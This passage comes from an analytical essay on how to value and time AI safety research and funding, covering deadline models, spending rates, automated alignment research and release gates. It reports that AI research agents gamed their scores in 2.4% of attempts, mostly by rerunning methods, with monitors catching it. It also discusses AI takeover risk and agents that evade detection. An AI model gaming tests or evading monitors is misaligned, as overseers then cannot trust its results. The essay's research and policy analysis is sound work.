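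These conclusions concern a more ambitious goal than averting a particular catastrophe. Averting one may not require a guarantee for every task or a complete account of human values. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* suggests that, for certain tasks, people might be able to prove how much agreement is enough to avoid dangerous situations with high probability. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that alignment research has value, but calls for more funding now to make institutions and societies more resilient. That is a reasonable response to a low q, since resilience can reduce the harm even if alignment fails.

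### What failure teaches

As work continues without success, people learn that D is larger than the total so far. Under the log-uniform distribution, the chance that the next unit solves the problem, once z units have failed, is

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Failure so far makes the remaining possibilities more likely, so it can raise the value of further work even as it lowers the overall chance of success. In the three-deadline example, if people reach 2027 with 5,000 units done and no solution, the value of a unit rises by 30%, to 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the overall chance of success by the deadline falls from 53% to 39%.

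Taken literally, the updated formula eventually gives absurd results. After about 368,000 failed units, each further failure makes the next unit more likely to succeed, because the formula treats success by 1,000,000 units as certain. The chance would rise from 1 in 368,000 then to 1 in 95,000 after 900,000 units. Allowing even a modest chance that no solution exists removes the problem. If people start out 80% sure that a solution exists, they should be 57% sure after 100,000 failed units and 6% sure after 900,000, and the value of the next unit keeps falling up to 1,000,000 units.

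Another option is the Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen proposed for the difficulty of building general AI. It has no upper bound, and after z failed units the next one succeeds with probability α/z, where α is a constant that depends on how hard such problems tend to be. Under both distributions, the value of a unit is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, which is the feature that matters most in the deadline example.

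*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a kind of learning that these formulas leave out. A solver can try many approaches, each either valid or flawed, and doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard. Work on a valid approach succeeds sooner if the problem is easy. When an approach has produced nothing, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

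Suppose, as in one of Wu's illustrations, that half of all approaches are valid, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. After one unit of effort on a first approach fails, the chance that it is valid drops from 50% to 20.1%. If the solver then spends a unit on a second approach and fails again, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 55% to 59%. Failure is weaker evidence against an approach when the problem is hard, so the chance that the first approach is valid rises to 20.8%.

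This small change alters the best strategy. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, he should work on one approach at a time and never return to one he has given up. If he doesn't know, he should sometimes return to old approaches before developing a new one. He should also never permanently stop trying new approaches if even a hard problem has a solution, but if a hard problem has no solution, only a limited number are worth starting.

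This model has an impatient solver but no deadline, so AI safety researchers can't use it to decide when to change direction. It does show that W is a crude measure, because a hundred units of work on a method that has already failed many times may add much less to the chance of success than ten units on an untried one. Units also differ in quality. Cotton-Barratt weights each unit by its relevance, partly to allow for what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing which work will be useful when a risk is far off.

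All these ways of learning require people to recognise success. A fusion reactor either produces cheap power or doesn't, but a safety method may appear to work until a more capable system defeats it. Researchers could therefore stop too early, believing they had passed D, or keep working long after they had done enough.

### Partial success

Much safety work consists of separate problems, such as preventing theft, monitoring agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, and solving some is better than solving none. Cotton-Barratt shows in an essay on whole fields of research that the actual benefits, as well as the expected ones, can then grow roughly with the logarithm of the work. Early effort solves the easy problems, and each later doubling of effort solves about as many as the one before.

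He checks this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers who divide their effort equally among all those still unsolved. After 200 units of effort they have solved 16, and after 1,000 they have solved 58. An extra unit at 1,000 achieves about a quarter as much as one at 200, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give. The match is worse near the beginning or end of a field. If one problem matters far more than all the others, he recommends returning to the all-or-nothing model.

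Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a different account of partial success, in which safety knowledge builds up and lowers the hazard from every later AI model by the same proportion. Halving the hazard throughout a period raises the chance of surviving it to the square root of its previous value. Gan starts from an illustrative 75% risk of catastrophe during a period of rapid progress, based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project. One halving of the hazard would reduce the risk to 50%, a second to 29% and a third to 16%.

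In such a model, every unit lowers the risk a little, whatever other people do, and a late unit still protects against later AI models. But a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so lowering the risk slightly will nearly always leave the outcome unchanged. We also can't use the model to work out how much a researcher-year is worth because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. This kind of model seems to better describe protections that work to different degrees, such as monitoring, while the all-or-nothing model suits a single technical problem whose solution everything else depends on.

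### When other people respond

So far we have assumed that each extra unit of work adds exactly one unit to the total. Cotton-Barratt calls this the assumption of unresponsive funding, and notes that it can fail in either direction. One person's work may persuade others that the field is worthwhile, but it may also leave them with less promising problems, so that they go elsewhere. If every two extra units caused someone else to withdraw one, each extra unit would be worth half as much, not counting any good that the people who left did in their new work.

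He expects other people's contributions to change little in the very short term. In the medium term, extra work may attract more, and in the long term it may displace some. If he is right, the assumption is safest for the earliest deadline, which accounts for most of the 2027 unit's value.

In his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt also considers an extreme case in which work leads to more work. The total grows exponentially, and anything that raises it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. If people had completed 5,000 units by 2027, one more would raise every later total by one part in 5,000. That means 2 extra units by 2029, 8 by 2036 and 32 by 2046. Whichever deadline turned out to be the real one, the chance of success would rise by

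1 / (5,000 × ln(y/x)) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁵

which is nearly five times the value with other people's work fixed.

The choice of assumption also affects which deadline to prepare for. Using median guesses from colleagues in 2015, Cotton-Barratt found that if other people's efforts stayed fixed, extra work for a world where AI arrived within twenty years was about three times as valuable as work for a later arrival. If work drew more people into the field, work for the later arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work for the early one. He thinks the truth lies between the two models, but the growth model assumes that a field keeps attracting people at the same rate until AI arrives, which is hard to believe over several decades.

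## Whether to do safety work early or late

In the three-deadline example, a unit of safety work finished in 2027 is worth about three and a half times as much as one finished in 2032, because it is in time for one more deadline. The comparison assumes that a year of research is equally useful whenever someone does it. Ord disputes this in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, where he gives one reason to wait and four to start early.

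### Research on a distant danger

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will matter. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may then become clear that AI was not the main danger, that she had studied an unimportant part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Later researchers may also have better tools. For these reasons, Ord thought specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

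In 2014, the danger from AI seemed decades away. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had surveyed 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the leading AI researchers, it was 2050. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which is about twelve years away rather than 25 to 35. Researchers can now also experiment on large language models, which did not exist in 2014 and may be the kind of system that becomes dangerous.

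If we nevertheless apply the factor of one tenth to the 2027 unit, its value falls from 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the 2032 unit, at 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, is worth nearly three times as much. Waiting is better whenever research in 2027 is less than about 28% as useful as research in 2032.

But nearsightedness depends on how far the work is from the danger. If the deadline turns out to be 2029, someone working in 2027 is only two years away from it and should see it fairly clearly. Suppose her work is fully useful against a 2029 deadline and useless against the two later ones. It is then worth

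0.3 × 14.5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁶

which is still two and a half times the value of the 2032 unit. On this assumption, waiting would be better only if the chance of a 2029 deadline were below about 15%, with the other two keeping their relative probabilities. Ord's argument is strong against specific research on a danger that is certainly decades away, and much weaker when the danger might be close.

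### What gains from an early start

Ord's four reasons for starting early mostly concern work that improves later work or increases the amount of it. One of them, course setting, means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. Suppose that a better choice of problems would make 1,000 researchers 10% more useful (invented figures). Making the change five years earlier would add the equivalent of 500 researcher-years of work.

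Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better management or political influence. A person who studies at the start of a career has longer to use what she learns. An organisation can improve itself too, for instance by becoming less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour or money now to have more of it later. Ord thinks that an early hour spent persuading others to join a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it less stable. He considers it quite plausible that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much as the same work later.

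An early deadline makes growth less attractive. In the three-deadline example, someone who spends 2027 recruiting and training others instead of doing research must produce about 3.5 extra units in 2032 to do equally well. That requires growth of about 29% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, which has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year. Even at 25%, one unit becomes only about three in five years, slightly less than the 3.5 needed. A good teacher who turns ten people into safety researchers would easily exceed that.

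The last reason is serial depth, the number of research stages that must be done one after another. If a safeguard needs four stages of two years each, people who start in 2030 can't finish it by 2036, however many of them there are. Ord was least certain of this reason. Examples in the business literature suggested delays of a couple of years at most, and he did not know whether deep research would need much longer.

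Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, work out a related problem for one person who must find a solution by a known date. At each moment she can pursue her initial idea, which might work at once but might be fundamentally flawed, or look for an alternative. Finding an alternative is only progress, and she needs more time to turn it into a solution. The value of progress therefore depends on the time left, τ, and falls to zero at the deadline. Suppose that the chance of completing the conversion in time is

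1 − e^(−τ/2)

with τ in years, a rule invented for illustration. An alternative found eight years before the deadline then has a 98% chance of becoming a solution. With two years left the chance is 63%, and with six months left it is 22%.

If a researcher doesn't need to limit her effort, she should look for alternatives first and turn to her initial idea when too little time remains to develop anything new. If she does want to limit her effort and is optimistic about the initial idea, it can be best to try that idea first, explore alternatives if it fails, and return to it near the end. This saves effort but lowers the overall chance of success. The effort spent on research matters very little compared with a catastrophe, so the first case seems a better guide for AI safety, and it favours exploring early. An unknown deadline weakens that advice somewhat, because someone who spends the first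 years only exploring will have nothing ready if the deadline comes early.

### Work for the case where AI comes soon

Cotton-Barratt replied to Ord in 2015 that uncertainty about the deadline is itself a reason to do more direct research early. Many people will be able to work on risks that arrive late, he argues, but only those already here can do anything about the ones that arrive soon. With other people's efforts fixed, he found work for AI arriving within twenty years about three times as valuable as work for AI arriving in the fifty years after that. The figure is the product of three ratios:

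0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

The 0.22 is the estimated probability that AI arrives soon divided by the estimated probability that it arrives later. The 1.5 allows for nearsightedness, since today's researchers can see more clearly what will help against a near danger and so waste less of their work on it. The 10 is the total work that people will eventually have done on the later problem divided by the total for the early one. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total, so a unit is worth ten times as much on the early problem.

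In his growth model, where work attracts more work, how much others will do by the deadline drops out of the calculation. What matters is how much they have done already, because one unit is a larger percentage of a smaller field. People had done about three times as much on the later problem, which gives

0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66

in favour of work for late AI.

These numbers are medians of a few guesses by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, with answers from 0.17 to 1.7. Five estimated each of the other factors without discussion. Their guesses for the ratio of total work were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. In the direct-work model, the product of the factors ranges from 0.12 using all the lowest guesses to 153 using all the highest. Cotton-Barratt warns that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse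 the conclusion.

He also says that the result depends quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If a unit's value fell only with the square root of the total, the factor of 10 would become about 3.2 and the two kinds of direct work would be almost equally valuable. If returns did not diminish at all, the factor would be 1, and work for late AI would be three times as valuable.

The twenty-year period in his calculation ends in 2035, and more than half of it has passed. He notes that the boundary between soon and later is arbitrary and can move. If it moved to 2038, Ord's present median, AI would be at least as likely to arrive early as late. If the other guesses stayed the same, the direct-work ratio would be at least 15 and the growth ratio at least 3, so both models would favour work for early AI. The other guesses have surely changed since 2015 too, but the low probability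 of early AI was the main reason against such work, and most forecasters no longer think it so low.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect early scenarios even when calculations favoured preparing for them. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, a person who prepares for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem pointless afterwards.

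### Taking the easy problems first

In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader argued that people who start sooner do a larger share of the total work. Another replied that this advantage is an illusion because solving the easy problems early leaves harder ones for everyone else, whose work then achieves less, and that this loss should cancel out the early starter's gain.

In an invented example, five separate problems take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of work to solve, and other people will do 14 units in total. One more person can add a single unit. If she works first, she solves the easiest problem, and the others have exactly enough for the remaining four. If she works last, the others have already solved the four easiest problems and done four-fifths of the hardest, and her unit completes it. Either way, her work raises the number of solved problems from four to five, so she shouldn't claim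 extra credit for going first.

The result changes if the deadline comes before the others arrive. A person who worked early will have solved one problem by then, whereas she would have solved none if she had planned to work later. It does not matter that she took the easiest problem, because nobody reaches the harder ones.

The same is true of the log-uniform model. For a given deadline, every unit of work finished in time adds the same amount, so if the deadline is 2046, a unit from 2027 is worth no more than one from 2040. The earlier unit is worth more overall only because it would also be in time for a deadline in 2029 or 2036. The objection therefore holds for a field with plenty of time and a fixed amount of future work, but not when the future work comes too late to use what the early worker left behind.

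### When to spend money

A funder can save money for later, which a researcher can't do with a year of his life. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast a single funder should spend to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI of roughly human ability across the board) goes well. In the simplest version of their model

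M′ = r × M − x

R′ = x^η

where M is the funder's money, r the rate of return, x the yearly spending and R the stock of research. M′ and R′ are the rates at which M and R change. The exponent η is below 1, so spending has diminishing returns within any one year. Their guess for research was 0.3. On that figure, spending ten times as much in a year buys only twice as much research, while spreading the same money over ten years buys ten times as much. A funder who saves everything for a final rush therefore wastes most of it.

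If AGI arrives when the stock is R, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R − R₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% at R₀, with its steepness set by l. For each possible date, the model multiplies Q by the probability that AGI arrives then, and the funder chooses spending to maximise the sum of these products. (The technical description omits the "1 /" in the formula for Q, but the simplified version includes it. Without it, Q would be above 1 and would fall as research increased.) The full model adds a second stock, influence over the companies that build AI, which fades quickly and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. It also includes a discount for other catastrophes.

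Cotton-Barratt's model has logarithmic returns, so each unit of work is worth less than the one before, whereas on the lower part of this model's S-curve each unit is worth more. A small gain in research raises the chance of success nearly three times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 10%. If people are far down the curve, it can be right to save until they can afford to reach the steep part, even though AGI might come first. Nobody knows which shape is closer to the truth, and the choice between spending now and saving can depend on it.

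The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year, were roughly

| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Here "easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. The hard row covers the widest range because a funder who starts low on the curve must spend quickly if AGI is close, but has good reason to save if it is far off.

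The actual spending rate at the time was at most 3%, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should probably spend more. Their estimate of the wealth behind effective altruism, $32.3 billion, soon went out of date, because more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A month later he added a version that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain. In that version, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, which is above what funders were spending but far below 35%.

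A warning that AGI is near makes savings more useful. In the model, a six-month warning, during which the funder spends 10% of the money, made the expected chance of success 36% higher than no warning did. With a one-year warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% higher. These are relative gains, so a 20% chance would become about 27% or 31%. The prospect of a warning also raised early spending, and the model's suggested settings help to explain why. In the final months, ten times as much money buys only 12% more new research, whereas doubling the research already done makes new research about 23% more productive, so people who have prepared can use the warning better. It is uncertain whether anyone would recognise the warning and believe it.

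The same work gives some support to the argument from serial depth. The best plan was to spend faster than in the standard case when research was highly serial, with progress depending on a few hard steps, and also when research was easy to divide among many people. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result surprising and left explaining it to future work, so it is only weak evidence.

They regard research by outsiders as the model's biggest omission. If universities and companies solve the problem without the funder's help, it hardly matters when the funder spends its money. This becomes more likely the longer AGI takes to arrive.

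### Researchers and funders

A researcher and a funder may therefore do best by preparing for different deadlines. Forethought reaches this conclusion by comparing three dates for full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date it asks how much good a person could do if that were the true one, which it calls leverage, and leaves the probability of the date to be multiplied in afterwards. For work to prevent a takeover by AI, leverage is

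reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

The risk is probably higher if AI research is automated soon, and fewer people will have worked on reducing it, so a skilled person can reduce it more. But the future may be more valuable if automation comes in 2035, which is a reason to focus on that scenario. If automation comes in 2027, a handful of people may seize control of the technology before institutions can respond. If it comes in 2045, authoritarian governments may have more influence over it. Two people at Forethought estimated the chances of avoiding such outcomes. One put the future at 29% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, and the other put it at 54% more valuable.

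Setting aside how likely each date is, a person should then concentrate on 2027 if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 30 to 50% more in that case. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this condition. In the three-deadline example they meet it easily, since a unit adds four times as much to the chance of success if the deadline is 2029 as if it is 2036. Funders are in a different position, because the field could not hire and train enough people in a year or two to use tens of billions of dollars well, while by 2035 new organisations could have grown and AI might do some of the work. Direct research therefore has the most leverage if timelines are short, and money has the most if they are medium.

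The estimates of the future's value are very uncertain. The two estimators' figures for how good the future would be in absolute terms differ by a factor of three to five, depending on the date, and they say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The reasoning about money and labour is more convincing because it does not depend on those guesses.

Ord now recommends that people as a group prepare for the whole range of dates when AI might arrive. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI coming soon. People already in the field may make the opposite mistake, assuming AI will come early when they should only prepare for the possibility. If AI comes late, there will be different leaders, companies and technologies, so plans that depend on the details of today's world will be much less useful. A new research field or a well-trained generation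 of researchers should keep more of its value. He gives the example of AI governance, which was the idea of a few people ten years ago and now employs hundreds.

Ord estimates that a book that needs five years to have an effect still keeps 80% of its value. This overstates the value of long projects, because the book comes too late in the cases where the fewest people have worked on the problem and an extra contribution is worth most. In the three-deadline example, a project that pays off in 2032 has a 70% chance of being in time but only 28% of the value of the same contribution in 2027. Ord accepts the general point and says that the field's neglect today sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. For that, it has to be several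 times better than the alternatives, which he thinks is often true.

With logarithmic returns, one can say how a group should divide its effort. Suppose that each unit of work can help with only one possible deadline. Its value is proportional to

probability of the deadline / work done for that deadline

so people should move towards whichever deadline has the highest ratio until the ratios are equal. The work for each deadline is then in proportion to its probability. In the example, the 2029 deadline is three-quarters as likely as the 2036 one but will have received only a quarter as much work, so it deserves more. The group cannot fully correct this, as there is too little time before 2029. Much research also helps with several deadlines, which makes the division less sharp. But this does explain why a sensible group does a mixture of things even if each member should simply do whatever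 adds most.

### Leaving the research to AI

Doing safety research by hand now might seem wasteful if AI systems will soon do it better and more cheaply than people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI could help alignment research as much as it is helping to build new models, a question that a later experiment partly answered.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training methods, running each method for about half an hour on one chip and comparing the results. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions,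 and they could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also kept one test for each behaviour hidden from the agents.

The agents' best methods improved all ten behaviours, mostly without harming general ability. They also did better on the hidden tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on their own ideas, which covered seven of the behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

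The contest was unequal because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the best attempt inflates the result, since some of the variation between attempts is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the inequality and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its new title limits the claim to failures that people already understand well enough to measure.

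The cost matters more for timing. An agent used about $4 an hour in AI services, not counting the chip, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Suppose that by 2036 such agents have multiplied the total work in the three-deadline example by ten, to 400,000 units, and that by 2046 the total is certainly enough. A researcher's own year of work, one unit, is then worth about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ in 2027 but 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ in 2032, so he should work now. A funder who waits until 2032 can buy 37.5 units of AI research for the price of one human unit. Together they are worth about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the human unit in 2027. That advantage disappears if an hour of AI research is worth less than about five-sixths as much as an hour of a person's. The tenfold increase is invented and the prices come from one experiment, but the difference between the researcher and the funder does not depend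 on the exact figures.

AI can also bring the deadline closer. If it doubles the pace of capabilities research, progress that would have taken eight years takes four. If it makes safety research only one and a half times as fast, researchers complete six years' worth of safety work before the deadline, instead of the eight they would have completed without AI. W at the deadline therefore falls by a quarter, even though every safety researcher has become more productive.

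Chen and colleagues give a reason why alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each trial was short. The more serious failures may appear only when an AI system has worked on a task for days. Safety researchers may need many of these long runs to observe such failures, while capabilities researchers usually get faster feedback.

### What must be ready before people can trust it

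Anyone who plans to leave safety research to AI has to be able to tell whether the results are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that this could go badly wrong even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone.

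Many of the tasks in such a plan have no clear test of success, and human judgement about them is unreliable. Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it behaves safely. They must use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well it predicts behaviour outside the test. People make mistakes in this work too, but mistakes by AI may be harder to find. Training rewards an AI system for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, or produce arguments that nobody can follow.

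Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine. Suppose ten studies all find a new system safe, and each has a 1 in 3 chance of being wrong (invented figures). If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong together could be about 10%. Studies by copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share a mistake.

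Scientists usually correct their errors eventually. Physicists believed for decades in the ether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not have time to correct their errors, because a company could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake in the evidence for its safety.

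The experiment by Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem because people had chosen the behaviours and the tests in advance, and a separate program did the scoring. Even so, monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent only reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none of the methods that the study reports came from cheating. This is reassuring about these agents under close supervision, but it is weaker evidence about agents that try harder to avoid detection, or about research for which nobody has written a test.

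Several conditions must therefore hold before people hand the harder research over to AI. The first AI system in the sequence must not be working towards a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues add that people need a way to train AI to make sound judgements where they cannot reliably check the answers. One approach is to train it on similar tasks that people can check, but they then need good reason to think that the skill carries over. Another is scalable oversight, which includes methods of breaking a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make. Existing methods do not deal well with pieces of evidence that could all be wrong in the same way.

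This preparatory research has an earlier deadline than the work it would make possible, and waiting for cheap AI labour to do it is a poor plan. AI can help, but people can rely on its help only where they have another way to check it. It is safer to delay research that already has good tests, and a funder might reasonably save some money for that research.

Some of the preparation can start now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking recently solved research problems that are too new to be in an AI system's training data and asking non-experts to solve them with the system's help. Because the right answers are known, researchers could measure how often a convincing result is wrong and find out which checks would have caught the error.

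## Delaying the deadline, and releases that wait for safety work

The deadline T, which we have treated as fixed so far, can change, because companies decide when to train and release AI systems and governments can restrict them. People can therefore improve the odds by delaying T as well as by adding to W. Although delaying a cut in emissions adds to the harm, delaying a dangerous AI system gives everyone who works on safety more time.

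### What a delay adds

If people complete k units of safety work a year, a delay of d years adds about kd units before the deadline. With the log-uniform distribution, the chance of success rises by

ln(1 + kd/W) / ln(y/x)

In the three-deadline example, 10,000 units are complete by the 2029 deadline. If k is 2,000, a year's delay raises the chance of success by ln(1.2)/ln(1,000), or 2.6 percentage points, from 33.3% to 36.0%. This value of k is invented but slightly cautious, since people in the example complete about 2,500 units a year just before the deadline. One day's delay is worth about 5.5 units, so someone who causes it does as much to avert the catastrophe as five or six people who each spend a year on research. In 2022, Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen made a case for buying time.

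In Cook and Corlouer's model, even a tenfold increase in spending in the final months before AGI adds little research, whereas spreading the same money over twice as many months would buy nearly twice as much.

A delay is worth more than this if late work is more useful than average. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it now is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, he argues, so researchers can learn from them what goes wrong. If each unit of late work counted as much as three average units, a year's delay would add 6.8 percentage points instead of 2.6.

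Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before AGI, and very slow progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists. In some, it is best to hurry towards AGI first, to reach the productive period sooner.

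That plan works only if people can keep a finished system under control while they study it. Bostrom's pause comes too late for safeguards that must be ready before training ends, such as protection against theft.

### What a delay costs

Waiting postpones whatever good the system would do. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. He assumes that people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without it, or a 2.5% chance of dying each year. In the example, the first year of delay raises the chance of success from 33.3% to 36.0%, a relative increase of 7.9%. For people who mainly want to live to see a safe launch, that outweighs the 2.5% chance of dying first. Each further year adds less, and after about seven and a half years waiting is no longer worthwhile.

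If the only downside of waiting were a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the same rule would give a delay of about 165 years. Neither figure is a guide to policy, since both assume that safety research never speeds up and that nobody else launches first. But they show how much the length of the delay depends on whose interests count. For people alive today, Bostrom mostly recommends a delay of less than ten years. He leaves the aim of minimising existential risk to future work and says other important factors also affect the best date.

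Waiting can fail to move T at all. If the leading company stops for a year and a rival is four months behind (invented figures), the delay is at most four months, and the rival may be less careful. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to military projects or to less cooperative countries. A pause that came too early might seem pointless afterwards, making people less willing to pause when it mattered.

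He also warns that computer chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. In the deadline model, the requirement D would then rise during the wait. A year's delay adds 20% to the total work in the example, so it helps only if D grows by less than 20%. If D doubled, the chance of success would fall by 7.4 percentage points.

It therefore matters what a company delays. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, warns against holding back a public release while development and internal use continue. The AI that a company uses to build its next system will help determine that system's goals, and by the time anyone debates the release, it may be too late to correct those goals. Meanwhile, the public and outside researchers fall further behind what the company knows. The essay's main example is Anthropic's Mythos,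 which the company began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later.

The essay's author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that an early release could help rivals speed up their own research. The author is far from confident in the conclusion. The argument is strongest against a long delay in releasing a model that poses little danger to the public, and the author believed Mythos was such a model.

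### A release that really waits

A release gate is a condition that a company must meet before it releases a system. If the gate works perfectly, the release waits until W reaches D, however long that takes, so safety work can never be too late or fall short. One more unit of safety work then brings the release forward by 1/k of a year (about 4.4 hours at 2,000 units a year) but does not lower the risk.

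Releasing the system 4.4 hours earlier would still prevent about 31,000 deaths if the system would eventually prevent nearly all of the 170,000 that occur each day. With a fixed deadline in 2029, the same unit would save an expected 116,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, assuming that failure would kill everyone. The real difference is probably much larger, because the first figure rests on a very generous view of what AI could do for health and the second leaves out future generations.

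A perfect gate might have to block a release for a very long time. If 10,000 units have not solved the problem, the example gives an even chance that D is above 100,000. At 2,000 units a year, the wait would then exceed 45 years. It is hard to imagine a company choosing to wait that long, or a government forcing it to while other countries went ahead.

### Why gates give way

Real gates lie somewhere between a fixed deadline and a perfect gate. Let g be the chance that the gate holds until D is met. Then

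chance of catastrophe = (1 − g) × chance that W falls short of D

Suppose g is 50%, an invented figure, and W is 10,000. One more unit of research lowers the risk by about 7 in a million, half as much as it would with no gate. Raising g by one percentage point lowers the risk by two-thirds of a percentage point, about as much as 920 more units of research would. Making a gate more reliable is therefore very valuable when safety work is likely to fall short. It also means that each further unit of research reduces the risk by less.

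A gate can fail because people misjudge whether they have reached D. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a constant 20% risk would pass three of these tests in a row about half the time. The tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because a company can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, if its leaders are willing to act on the results.

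Companies can also weaken the safety requirements they have to meet. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put the protections for its ASL-3 safety level in place. According to *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, it had weakened the security requirements for that level about a week earlier, so that they no longer covered theft by employees with any access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not sure that it was, and he objected to a company weakening a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

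METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in that situation, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company has a reasonable case that stopping alone would achieve little if a rival took its place. But a pledge that lapses whenever a rival is close gives the least protection when competition is most intense, which is also when companies are most likely to cut corners.

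### The trouble with waiting for the release date

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that release is often the wrong moment for a safety requirement. *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (2025) is mainly about rules that make companies disclose information, but he says the question also arises for other safety requirements.

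His first objection is that making a release wait for safety work causes researchers to rush that work. The gate is meant to delay the release until the work is done, but companies are in such a hurry to release their models that the release date becomes a deadline for the work, whatever the effect on its quality. Safety researchers drop more useful work to produce a report in a few days.

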